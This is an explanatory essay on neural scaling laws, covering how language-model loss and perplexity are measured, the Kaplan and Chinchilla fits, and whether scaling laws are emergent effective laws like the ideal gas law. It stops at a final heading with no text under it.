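# Neural scaling laws as emergent macroscopic regularities, and what they can forecast

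## What is a neural scaling law, and what does the loss measure?

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a neural network's error to the resources used to train it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training on examples. In a language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, the error is the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts the next piece of a text. The resources are the number of parameters, the amount of training text (data) and the number of arithmetic operations in training (compute). As any one of these grows, loss falls along a smooth curve that a power law describes well, provided the other two are large enough not to limit the improvement.

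It is surprising that a formula with a handful of constants can predict a large model's average error before anyone trains it, because the model has billions of parameters and nobody can say what most of them do. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compares this to gases, whose pressure, volume and temperature obey a simple relation although nobody tracks the molecules. What the loss measures determines how far the comparison holds and whether the curves can be used to anticipate dangerous abilities.

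### Next-token prediction, loss and perplexity

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary (50,257 in the models of Kaplan and colleagues) a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

Take the sentence "Rain fell all night." and suppose the model starts from the word "Rain". The probabilities below are invented.

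| Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|
| fell | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| all | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| night | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The last column adds up to 4.83, and dividing by four tokens gives a loss of 1.21. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here 3.3, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.3 equally likely options. If a better model gave "all" a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.20, the loss would drop to 1.03 and the perplexity to 2.8. Raschka (2026) goes through the same calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* and notes that "log-perplexity", the label on some recent charts, is the same as the loss.

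Loss also measures compression. An ideal code stores a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so the four tokens above would take about seven bits, and a model with a lower loss would need fewer. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the core of the process behind modern AI as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data.

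The loss is an average that weights every token equally, so the last digit of a calculation counts no more than a comma. A model can lower its loss by predicting either one better.

Developers compute the loss on held-out text, which they exclude from the training set. A model with enough parameters can memorise passages, and its loss on a memorised passage is a poor guide to how it will do on a new one. Kaplan and colleagues set aside about 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens for testing. Some kinds of text are much easier to predict than others, so a comparison over time needs one fixed test set. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, describes how OpenAI scored 13 of its models on a single held-out sample of its own code.

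Comparing models from different developers is harder because each may use its own tokenizer, the routine that cuts text into tokens. Suppose another tokenizer splits "night" into "ni" and "ght", and the model gives "ni" a probability of 0.50 and "ght" a probability near 1. The probability of the whole sentence is almost the same as before, but the total of 4.83 is now averaged over five tokens instead of four. The loss drops from 1.21 to 0.97 even though the model predicts the text no better.

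Taylor and McCoy measured how much this matters for 18 models on WikiText-2, a public test text. Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer splits the text into 288,768 tokens, while Mistral's Mixtral tokenizer splits it into 328,704. To correct for the difference, they multiply a model's loss by its own token count and divide by the count of a reference tokenizer. This raises the perplexity of Mixtral 8x7B from 4.10 to 4.99, which is enough to change a ranking. Lower perplexity is better, and Mixtral beats Google's Gemma 3 27B (4.74) on raw scores, but Gemma is slightly ahead after correction (4.90). Another remedy is to report bits per byte of the original text, which does not depend on the token count.

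### The power law and the irreducible loss

The simplest useful scaling law is

L = E + A·C^(−α)

where L is the loss and C the compute, and researchers fit the constants E, A and α to the results of actual training runs. E is the irreducible loss. Text is not fully predictable: after "Rain fell all", the words "night", "day" and "afternoon" are all reasonable, and even an ideal predictor has to spread its probability among them. A sets the size of the gap between the loss and E at the start of the curve. The exponent α sets how fast that gap closes.

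Let E = 1, A = 2 and α = 0.15, and count compute in multiples of some small run.

| Compute | Loss | Fall since the previous row | Loss minus E | Slope of raw loss on log-log axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | | 2.00 | |
| 10 | 2.42 | 0.58 | 1.42 | −0.094 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 | −0.082 |
| 1,000 | 1.71 | 0.29 | 0.71 | −0.069 |
| 10,000 | 1.50 | 0.21 | 0.50 | −0.056 |

Each row uses ten times as much compute as the one above it, and the resulting drop in loss is about 71% of the previous drop, because 10^(−0.15) is about 0.71. Halving the gap between the loss and E takes roughly a hundredfold increase in compute.

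Researchers usually draw these curves with both axes logarithmic. Taking logs of L − E = A·C^(−α) gives log(L − E) = log A − α·log C, which is a straight line of slope −α. The raw loss L does not give a straight line, because its slope flattens from −0.094 to −0.056 (last column) as E makes up a growing share of the loss. A straight line extended through the first two points would give a loss of 1.26 at 10,000 units of compute, where the true curve gives 1.50. At a million units the same line would reach 0.82, which is impossible because it is below the floor E.

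In practice, nobody knows E, so researchers have to estimate it together with A and α. Over a narrow range of scales, a higher floor with a steeper exponent can fit almost as well as a lower floor with a shallower one, but the two fits diverge when extrapolated.

### From Hestness to Hoffmann

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu gave the first broad evidence that such curves are regular across tasks in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task, they shuffled a training set and split it into subsets that roughly doubled in size over two to three orders of magnitude. They searched for the best model at each size and scored these models on the same validation data. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that do most AI training).

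Hestness and colleagues found that error fell as a power of the amount of data in every domain they tested. The exponent was 0.066 for models predicting the next word and about 0.094 for models predicting the next character. Image and speech models improved faster, with exponents of about 0.3 for their error rates. Most existing theory predicted 0.5 or 1, so the measured values had no explanation. Better designs lowered the curve without making it much steeper. Two quite different word-model architectures had almost the same exponent, and changing the optimiser (the rule that updates the parameters) lowered the character-model curve by about 5% but barely changed its slope. The researchers expected each curve to flatten eventually as it approached an irreducible error, but they saw this only on toy problems.

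Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, turned to the transformer, the architecture on which most large language models still rest. Their models ran from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their training sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. They fitted a separate power law for each resource, in each case making sure that the other resources were not the bottleneck:

- loss falls as the 0.076 power of the number of parameters;
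- loss falls as the 0.095 power of the number of training tokens;
- loss falls as the 0.050 power of compute, if the developer divides the compute optimally.

These exponents are small, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower 48-layer model of similar size.

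None of these fits includes E. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign that their models were close to a floor, though they noted that one must exist and that the straight lines must eventually bend. They guessed that the floor was about 1.7 per token, based on the point where two of their laws start to contradict each other, but warned that the figure was highly uncertain.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula. At DeepMind they trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

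L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, A = 406.4, B = 410.7 and E = 1.69. The term in N is the price of a model too small to represent the patterns in text, and the term in D is the price of too little training. The value of E sits very close to the 2020 guess of 1.7. That is probably less impressive than it looks, because the two groups used different tokenizers and different text.

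Training compute is roughly 6·N·D operations, so with a fixed budget, a larger model must be trained on less data. If we choose N and D to minimise the loss under that constraint, both terms of the formula shrink as compute to the power of about −0.15. This gives the simple law again, with α = 0.15, the value in the table above.

According to the formula, common practice was to train large models on too little data. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a penalty of 0.05 for limited size and 0.25 for limited data, for a total loss of 1.99. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted penalties are 0.08 for size and 0.16 for data, for a total loss of 1.94.

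Chinchilla performed better than Gopher, with a perplexity of 7.16 against 7.75 on one standard test text. Hoffmann and colleagues cautioned that a model with four times the training data is more likely to have been trained on parts of a public test, so they put more weight on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on it and Gopher 60.0%.

The exact constants are less reliable than the broader result that parameters and data should grow together. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partially reconstructed the original data, found that the published formula does not fit them adequately, and reported substantially different estimates. A value such as E = 1.69 is best read as a rough estimate for one tokenizer and one mix of text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats the broader result as reproduced.

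### What developers do with the laws

A developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once. It can first train a series of small models, fit a scaling law to the results and estimate what the large run will achieve. Hestness and colleagues proposed using such curves to project how much compute a target accuracy would need. They also used the curves to find training problems. When their word-level language models began to drift above the line at 10% of the full dataset, they took this as a sign of poor settings, and raising the batch size and learning rate usually closed much of the gap.

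The other main use of scaling laws is deciding how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data. Under the 2020 fits, the best use of ten times more compute is to train a model 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times more data, while the 2022 fits give about 3.2 times more of each. The fits differ partly because the two groups set the learning rate differently over the course of a run. Hoffmann and colleagues tested both by training two models on equal budgets, one with 4.7 billion parameters, about the best size under the 2020 fits, and one with 2.8 billion, about the best size under the 2022 fits. The smaller model reached the lower loss.

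Their rule is about 20 tokens per parameter, and many developers now deliberately go far past it. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,875 per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, the 20-to-1 ratio is optimal only for lowering the loss on a fixed training budget. A company that will run a model billions of times has good reason to spend extra on training a small one, because it will be cheaper to run.

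### Pretraining and post-training

All of these laws describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The result is a base model. Post-training is all the training that follows, including fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that pass some check, such as a correct proof or working code. Raschka says that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge. The harness is the software around the trained model that gives it tools and lets it work through long tasks.

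A base model's loss is a limited guide to the ability of the product built from it. Two companies could start from base models with the same loss and end up with systems of quite different ability because one did more or better post-training.

### A predictable average

Even within pretraining, a scaling law predicts the average loss over millions of tokens, so it doesn't isolate any particular skill. Kaplan and colleagues compared their scaling relations to the ideal gas law in 2020, but they also warned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide qualitative changes in what models can do, much as the steady growth of an economy doesn't show which new technologies are behind it.

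Chinchilla's developers predicted that a model of about its size would beat Gopher with the same compute, and it did. Outside forecasters underestimated progress on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. In 2021, a group of 73 expected, on average, that the best score would reach 63.4% by June 2023, but Chinchilla passed that mark in March 2022. Its average score was higher than Gopher's, but it did worse on four subjects, including college mathematics.

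Later in 2022, several papers, including one by Jason Wei and colleagues, reported what looked like larger surprises. On some tasks, smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Nobody had predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Wei's group called them "emergent abilities". Developers could now forecast a model's loss before training it, but they still didn't know what new things it would be able to do.

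## What does complexity science mean by emergence?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) traces its use of the word "emergent" to a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. The word has a long history in complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts, such as fluids, ant colonies and economies. Researchers there mostly use it when a few large-scale quantities can describe a system without the details of its parts, which makes the system easier to predict. A gas is the simplest example of such a system.

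### A gas in three numbers

Four litres of air at 20 °C and atmospheric pressure contain about 10^23 molecules. A full description, which physicists call the microstate, would give every molecule's position and velocity. That takes six numbers per molecule, or about 6 × 10^23 in all. The list would be useless almost at once, because molecules in air collide billions of times a second and each path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, as *Prediction* (2010) points out.

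A pressure gauge, a ruler and a thermometer give three numbers instead: the pressure P, the volume V and the absolute temperature T. They obey the ideal gas law,

PV = NkT

where N is the number of molecules, which a chemist can find by weighing the gas, and k is a constant, 1.38 × 10^(−23) joules per kelvin. For the four litres of air, P = 10^23 × 1.38 × 10^(−23) × 293 / 0.004, or about 101,000 pascals, which is one atmosphere. If a piston squeezes the air into two litres at the same temperature, the pressure doubles. No molecule's position enters either calculation.

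Coarse-graining means replacing the microstate with a few aggregate quantities. In a gas, the aggregates are averages over molecules, and the gas law follows from them. A molecule of mass m that crosses a box of length L at speed v hits a given end wall once every 2L/v seconds and transfers momentum 2mv each time, so its average push on the wall is mv²/L. Adding up N molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives a pressure of Nm⟨v²⟩/V, where ⟨v²⟩ is the average squared speed in that direction. Temperature is proportional to the same average, since m⟨v²⟩ = kT, so PV = NkT. Every arrangement of molecules with the same average gives the same pressure, so an enormous number of microstates share the same P, V and T.

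The gas law is an effective law, meaning a law among coarse-grained variables that can be used for prediction without reference to the level below. It works because the coarse variables screen off the molecules, meaning that once the volume and temperature are known, learning where one molecule is does not improve a prediction of the pressure. The random fluctuations in an average over N molecules shrink as 1/√N, which for 10^23 molecules is a few parts in a trillion, and the individual molecules would matter only at that precision.

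In *What Is a Macrostate?* (2003), Shalizi and Moore made this into a test for choosing variables. A set of variables is good if its present values predict its future as well as its entire history would. Pressure, volume and temperature pass for a gas near equilibrium. The magnetic field around a piece of iron fails, because the iron's response also depends on earlier fields. Adding the iron's current magnetisation makes that history unnecessary. *Software in the natural world* (2024) gives a stronger version, in which one can predict the large-scale process optimally while ignoring how the small scale carries it out.

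Shalizi and Moore call a coarse description emergent when it predicts its own future more efficiently than the finer description does. Their example is a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, where internal energy is the only large-scale quantity that still fluctuates. Specifying the internal energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 (87%) still help predict its value a millisecond later. Specifying the microstate takes 6.6 × 10^20 bits, and half of that information is useless for prediction after a nanosecond. Some coarse descriptions predict less efficiently than the finer ones, so averaging alone does not guarantee emergence.

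Fluid dynamics extends the same idea to matter whose properties vary from place to place. An engineer divides the water in a pipe into small volumes, averages over the molecules in each one to get a density, velocity and pressure, and predicts the flow from equations in those quantities. This description is more detailed than the gas law's three numbers but much less detailed than one that tracks every molecule. Shalizi and Moore see no conflict between such levels of description, because each is used to answer a different question.

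### Anderson's argument

The gas law is unusually easy to derive. Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972) concerns systems where going from the parts to the whole is much harder. Anderson accepted reductionism, the view that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but rejected the "constructionist" hypothesis that a scientist who knows those laws could use them to reconstruct the world. Chemistry obeys the laws of physics and cell biology obeys those of chemistry, but he argued that each level needs its own concepts and laws, and that the research needed to find them is as fundamental as any other.

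His main evidence came from symmetry. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip. The nitrogen can pass through the base by quantum tunnelling, which turns the pyramid inside out about 3 × 10^10 times a second. Over time the molecule therefore favours neither orientation, as the symmetry of the underlying laws requires. Hydrogen phosphide, which has the same shape but twice the weight, flips a tenth as often. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never flip, and in a large crystal the equivalent change would take longer than the age of the universe. The same equations apply in every case, but a large enough system settles into a state less symmetric than the laws that govern it, which physicists call broken symmetry.

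Anderson's most striking example was superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some cold metals. Physicists had all the fundamental laws needed to explain it for 30 years before anyone did. He concluded that scientists should expect synthesis, working from the parts to the whole, to be "all but impossible" in general, while analysis, working from the whole to its parts, is often fruitful. He set gases aside because they keep the symmetry of the underlying laws, so the gas law is a clear example of an effective law but a poor example of the difficulty he described.

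### Coarse-graining systems that allow no shortcut

Some systems look too intricate for any simple large-scale law. The physicist Stephen Wolfram made this case with cellular automata, rows of cells that change colour in steps. In the simplest kind, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the next colour for each of the eight possible combinations of three cells, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Under some of them, the only known way to find the millionth row is to compute all the rows before it. Wolfram called such systems computationally irreducible and suggested that they are common in nature, which would explain why physicists have so much trouble with complex systems.

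Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006), in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, objected that physicists rarely want every detail. They grouped the cells into blocks, gave each block a single colour, and searched for a rule that would correctly evolve the row of blocks. For every possible starting row, running the original rule and then coarse-graining had to give exactly the same result as coarse-graining first and then running the new rule.

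Rule 146 shows how this can work. A cell turns black if it and both neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. The resulting pattern looks random. But if we group the cells in threes and colour a block black only if all three of its cells are black, the blocks follow rule 128, taking one step for every three steps of rule 146. Under rule 128, a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. The blocks behave this way because three black cells in a row can only come from five black cells in a row under rule 146, so a solid black stretch loses one cell from each end at every step, and one block from each end after three steps. Because the block colours screen off the cells, changing a cell in the starting row without changing any block's colour has no effect on how the blocks evolve, even though it can alter the fine pattern more and more widely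 over time.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules and suspected that the other 16 only needed more computing power. One of the 240 is rule 110, which can carry out any computation and is therefore undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every question about its long-run behaviour. They admit that its coarse description is trivial. They coloured a block black only if it showed a five-cell pattern that rule 110 never produces, so every block turns white after one coarse step and stays white. They got a more useful result from another universal automaton, with 14 colours, whose coarse version tracks three kinds of persistent structure and ignores everything else.

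The trivial case matters because a coarse law can be perfectly reliable and still contain no information we want. Many automata also have several valid coarse-grainings. Israeli and Goldenfeld concluded that the system determines which ones work, and that observers choose among those according to their interests.

### Emergence without surprise

Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, use the same test as a general definition of emergence. A large-scale theory emerges from a small-scale one if a fixed coarse-graining maps small-scale states to large-scale states, and coarse-graining before letting time pass gives the same result as coarse-graining afterward. They allow the match to be approximate and to hold only in a limited domain. Fluid mechanics, for example, needs many molecules in each small volume.

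Carroll and Parola deliberately leave "novel" and "unexpected" out of their definition of emergence. Those words depend on the observer, and a property that seems impossible to derive may be one that nobody has derived yet. They ask instead how short a recipe can describe the coarse-graining, which turns a microstate into a macrostate. For a gas or a fluid, the recipe is a compact formula. Density, for instance, is the number of molecules times their mass, divided by the volume. They call this direct emergence.

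Carroll and Parola's contrasting example is the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton in which small clusters of live cells, called gliders, travel across the grid. No definition of a glider is much shorter than a list of the cell patterns that count as one. They call this incompressible emergence and suggest that it accounts for much of what people mean by surprise. Few people would guess from the game's rules that gliders exist, whereas a fluid's behaviour makes sense once we learn that it consists of molecules.

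All these examples show weak emergence, in which the large-scale behaviour follows in principle from the small-scale rules. Strong emergence would need large-scale ingredients that the parts do not determine even in principle, and Carroll and Parola see no reason in known physics to expect it. A language model can show only weak emergence, because its parameters and input together fix its output probabilities.

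### Conditions for emergence in language models

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) apply this tradition to language models in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. Their minimum signature of emergence is a coarse-graining that shortens the description of a system and still predicts its behaviour. They explicitly do not require abrupt change, and they give fluid dynamics as an example of a new description with no discontinuity. They add five conditions, at least some of which should typically hold.

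| Condition | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more parts produces a new organisation with a simpler description | Enough molecules behave as a fluid |
| Criticality | The system reorganises rapidly as one variable changes | A metal becomes magnetic as it cools |
| Compression | The system itself uses a compressed representation to work better | A network that predicts board-game moves may track the board |
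| Novel bases | A small "alphabet" forms that can encode a large range of inputs | Filters in the visual system that respond to a spot and its surround |
| Generalization | Abilities gained on one task help with different ones | Spatial maps in the brain also serve for non-spatial information |

Abruptness appears only under criticality, and it is not enough by itself to establish emergence. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a computer program may start working only when its last piece is in place, and that this jump does not make the program's behaviour emergent.

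They also distinguish two kinds of system. In "knowledge-out" systems, many simple and nearly identical parts produce complex behaviour. Quartz crystals, for example, generate a voltage under pressure because of how their silicon and oxygen atoms bond, although nobody designed or selected them to do so. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as organisms, brains, economies and language models, the parts have absorbed structure from a complex environment. A flock of birds is a mild example, because evolution shaped birds to follow the rules that produce flocking. Each bird keeps its distance, matches its neighbours' direction and stays close to the group, and the flock avoids obstacles.

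This distinction raises the standard of evidence for language models. Training adjusts every parameter individually, so a new ability may have been built piece by piece from the training data. Krakauer and colleagues therefore argue that performance alone is not enough evidence of emergence, and that researchers should also identify coarse-grained variables inside the network and show that these explain or predict its behaviour. One candidate is the internal representation of the board that researchers found in a small transformer trained only on legal moves in the game Othello. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious even here, because another study described that representation as a large "bag of heuristics".

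This standard applies to claims about what happens inside a model. Whether a scaling law counts as an effective law is a separate question.

### Two kinds of prediction

Wei and colleagues defined emergence differently. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models lack it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. They contrasted such abilities with the loss, whose curves had stayed predictable over more than seven orders of magnitude. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) describes their definition as the first specific to language models and the one researchers now use most.

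Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, also define emergence by difficulty, but of a different kind. They call a system's behaviour emergent when it is hard to predict from the dynamics of its parts. Chemists know a great deal about single water molecules, but waves are hard to predict from that knowledge. We can calculate exactly how any one artificial neuron will respond to a given input, but nobody learned from this that transformers would learn to copy passages from earlier in a text. Transformers picked up this ability in training, without the special copying mechanism that designers had added to an earlier summarisation system.

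Some researchers associate emergence with predictability and others with its absence. Much of the conflict disappears once we specify what is being predicted and from what. Predicting macro from macro means forecasting one large-scale quantity from others, such as the pressure of a gas from its volume and temperature. Predicting macro from micro means working out the large-scale behaviour from the parts. The same property can be easy to predict in one way and very hard in the other. Physicists could measure the temperature at which a metal becomes superconducting, and rely on the result, long before they could explain superconductivity from the behaviour of electrons.

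| Work | Prediction at issue | Emergence means that the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer and colleagues | Macro from macro, with a compressed description | succeeds |
| Carroll and Parola | Macro from macro, after coarse-graining | succeeds, at least approximately |
| Anderson | Macro from micro | is all but impossible in general |
| Holtzman and colleagues | Macro from micro | is hard |
| Wei and colleagues | Large models' abilities from small models' abilities | fails |

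The first four rows are compatible. An effective law can be reliable at its own level and very hard to derive from the level below. Such a law is valuable because it offers the only practical way to predict how the whole behaves when nobody can calculate this from its parts.

Wei and colleagues' definition does not fit this sense of emergence as easily. The scores of small and large models are both macroscopic measurements, so the failure is in predicting one macroscopic quantity from another. In the terms of complexity science, an ability is emergent under their definition when nobody has yet found an effective law for it in the available variables. This is nearly the opposite of what "emergent" means for a gas, whose macroscopic variables do follow an effective law.

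Failures like this happen in physics. Steam at atmospheric pressure contracts as it cools, and the gas law describes it well down to about 100 °C. Extending the law to 90 °C gives a volume about 1,600 times too large, because the steam has condensed. This would surprise a forecaster who had only measurements of hot steam, unless they also had a table of water's boiling points. Surprise in Wei and colleagues' sense likewise depends on which measurements the forecaster has. They acknowledge that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better training data could make it appear in a smaller model.

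Separating the two predictions does not settle what emergence is or which large-scale variables are worth having. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) calls the definition of emergence unresolved and notes that proposed numerical measures of it can rank the same system differently. A large-scale law lets us ignore the details only when predicting the quantities it covers. For example, nitrogen and carbon monoxide have almost the same molecular weight and follow the gas law almost equally well at ordinary temperatures and pressures. Pressure, volume and temperature predict one another in both gases, but nobody could tell from those three numbers which gas is poisonous.

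## Are scaling laws emergent laws in the way the gas laws are?

A scaling law relates a few aggregate quantities without describing individual parameters, much as the gas law leaves out individual molecules. One could therefore argue that scaling laws are emergent in the sense complexity scientists use. No published work seems to make the whole argument, so the version below combines parts that appear in several places.

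1. The loss is a coarse-grained variable. It averages over millions of predicted tokens and depends on up to billions of parameters.
2. A few aggregate inputs predict it: the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute, for a fixed recipe (architecture, data mix, optimiser and training schedule).
3. Given those inputs, the values of individual parameters add almost nothing to the prediction. The inputs screen them off.
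4. A scaling law is therefore an effective law.
5. Effective laws are the mark of emergence, so scaling laws are emergent laws.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make the most similar argument in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They accept the first two premises, that the most lawful quantities in deep learning are usually aggregate statistics over many parameters and examples, and that only three variables govern the final loss within a family of architectures. They class scaling laws as "simple empirical laws", alongside the laws of Kepler, Boyle, Hooke and Ohm. They conclude from this that a theory of deep learning is on its way, which is a different claim from saying that scaling laws are emergent.

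Kaplan and colleagues come closest to the third premise, because they compare scaling laws to the ideal gas law on the grounds that both hold regardless of most microscopic details. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, Lu (2026) applies the same idea to compute, interpreting it as "logical compute", an abstraction that counts the model's work and omits most details of how the hardware does it.

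The last premise comes from complexity science, where not everyone accepts it. Under Carroll and Parola's definition, a successful coarse-grained theory is sufficient for emergence. Krakauer and colleagues call such a theory necessary but not sufficient.

### How well do the inputs predict the loss?

Scaling laws and gas laws both appear only when their inputs are measured in the right way. When Kaplan and colleagues counted every parameter, the loss seemed to depend strongly on the number of layers as well as on model size. When they left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors, models of different depths fell on a single curve, except those with fewer than two layers or extreme proportions. Similarly, the pressure of a gas at fixed volume is proportional to its absolute temperature, not its Celsius temperature, so heating it from 10 °C to 20 °C raises the pressure by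 only about 3.5%. Simon and colleagues warn that most macroscopic statistics obey no simple law, or seem not to until they are plotted against the right quantity.

With the right variables, one equation covers model size and data together. Kaplan and colleagues fitted

L = [(8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.8 + 5.4 × 10^13 / D]^0.095

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a billion parameters and 10 billion tokens, the first term is about 9,000 and the second 5,400, which gives a loss of 2.48. With unlimited data the second term vanishes and the loss is 2.38.

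We can partly support the premise about screening off without an experiment. If we swap two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, the network computes exactly the same function. A layer of 1,000 neurons therefore has about 10^2,567 possible orderings, all with the same loss. Similarly, swapping identical molecules leaves a gas's pressure unchanged.

A harder test is whether networks that compute different functions also reach the same loss. The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single starting parameter by about 10^(−10) could affect the trained network as much as drawing all the starting values afresh. Havlík compares this sensitivity to that of the weather. It doesn't rule out the third premise, because a gas is also chaotic and its pressure is still steady. Developers start each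 training run from random values, yet the resulting losses lie close to a smooth curve. The losses would scatter if the exact starting values mattered much to them.

The screening is much less precise than in a gas, though. The pressure of four litres of air fluctuates by a few parts in a trillion, while changing the shape of a network at a fixed number of parameters moves its loss by a few percent. The third premise is therefore true to within a few percent of the loss. Those few percent matter because the exponents are so small. Lowering the loss by 3% takes about 50% more parameters at an exponent of 0.076, or about 85% more compute at the compute exponent of 0.050.

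### The two laws compared

| | Ideal gas law | Scaling law |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Pressure, volume, temperature and number of molecules, which all describe the gas as it is now | Loss and number of parameters, which describe the trained model, and data and compute, which describe how developers made it |
| Equation | PV = NkT | A power law in compute, or a fitted formula in parameters and data |
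| Universality | Every dilute gas has the same equation and the same k | The form recurs across many tasks, but constants and exponents differ |
| Theory underneath | Kinetic theory yields the whole law | Partial explanations exist, and none reliably predicts the exponents in advance |
| Limits of validity | The law fails at high pressure and near condensation, and physicists can estimate where from the properties of the molecules | The law holds for one recipe, and researchers mostly learn where it fails by testing |
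| Equilibrium | The gas is at or near equilibrium | Training usually stops before the loss levels off |

Scaling laws differ from the gas laws more in their variables than in their equations. A chemist can measure a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without knowing where the gas came from. Nobody can determine the number of training tokens from a model's parameters alone, because that number describes how the model was trained. A piston can also compress a gas and let it expand again, whereas a developer who wants a different point on a scaling curve usually trains another model.

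A scaling law is more like Kepler's third law than Boyle's law. It compares separate models, as Kepler's law compares separate planets, whereas Boyle's law describes how one sample of gas behaves as its pressure changes. Kepler's law is also a power law, in which the length of a planet's year grows as the 1.5 power of the size of its orbit.

Kaplan and colleagues also found a relation that does follow a single system through time. After a brief initial phase, a model's training loss is the sum of two terms, one fixed by model size and the other falling as the 0.76 power of the number of update steps, so that ten times as many steps leaves about 17% of it. They could roughly predict the loss after much longer training from the early part of a training curve. This fits Carroll and Parola's definition better than the law across model sizes does, because the aggregate state at one time predicts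 the aggregate state later without reference to the parameters' values.

The gas law is clearly more universal than neural scaling laws. The constants in the equation for N and D above depend on the vocabulary and the tokenizer, and Kaplan and colleagues attach no fundamental meaning to them. In 2020 they did not know which of their results reflected the structure of language and which would hold elsewhere. The exponents that Hestness and colleagues measured also differed several-fold between kinds of data. In this respect, scaling laws are more like Hooke's law, which has the same form for every spring but requires measuring each spring's stiffness.

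Some evidence suggests that the regularity extends beyond one dataset. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on kinds of text that differed from the training data, the loss was higher than on text like the training data, but the gap stayed roughly constant as both losses improved.

Kaplan and colleagues also wanted a theory that would explain their scaling laws as statistical mechanics explains thermodynamics. Six years later, Simon and colleagues report that no framework can robustly predict the exponents from the data and architecture in realistic settings. There are partial explanations, however. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, for example, traces a power law in training time to two components of almost every language model, the softmax function (which turns a network's raw scores into probabilities) and the loss.

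The lack of a full theory is a weak reason to deny that scaling laws are laws. Kepler published his third law in 1619, and Newton explained it in 1687. Boyle published his gas law in 1662, and physicists took even longer to agree on its molecular explanation.

The gas law describes a limit, whereas neural scaling laws may describe how networks approach one. Physicists derive the gas law for infinitely many molecules, and it works for a real bottle of gas because the bottle is close enough to that limit. According to Simon and colleagues, many theorists believe that a practical network is likewise a noisy, finite approximation to an infinitely large one. They call this the Discretization Hypothesis and compare it to solving an equation on a grid, where a finer grid gives a smaller error. Nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it.

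If it is right, the number of parameters in a scaling law acts like the fineness of the grid, and the law describes how fast the error shrinks on the way to the limit. The closest analogue in a gas would then be not the gas law but the random fluctuation in pressure, which also follows a power law, shrinking as 1/√N with the number of molecules N.

Two of the laws in Kaplan and colleagues' paper contradict each other at around 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, give or take a factor of ten, so the fits must fail by then. Even at ordinary scales, according to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), the relationship is clear only for model parameters, varying amounts of data from one fixed distribution, and loss on that same kind of text. The industry now also uses "scaling" for reinforcement learning, longer chains of reasoning and extra compute when a model is in use, none of which the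 pretraining laws cover.

The comparison is weakest on equilibrium. The gas law describes a system that has settled down. Under the 2020 fits, the most efficient use of compute is to stop training while the loss is still about 10% above the value it would eventually reach, so a law for the loss at that point describes a process stopped before it settled.

### Thermodynamics inside a training run

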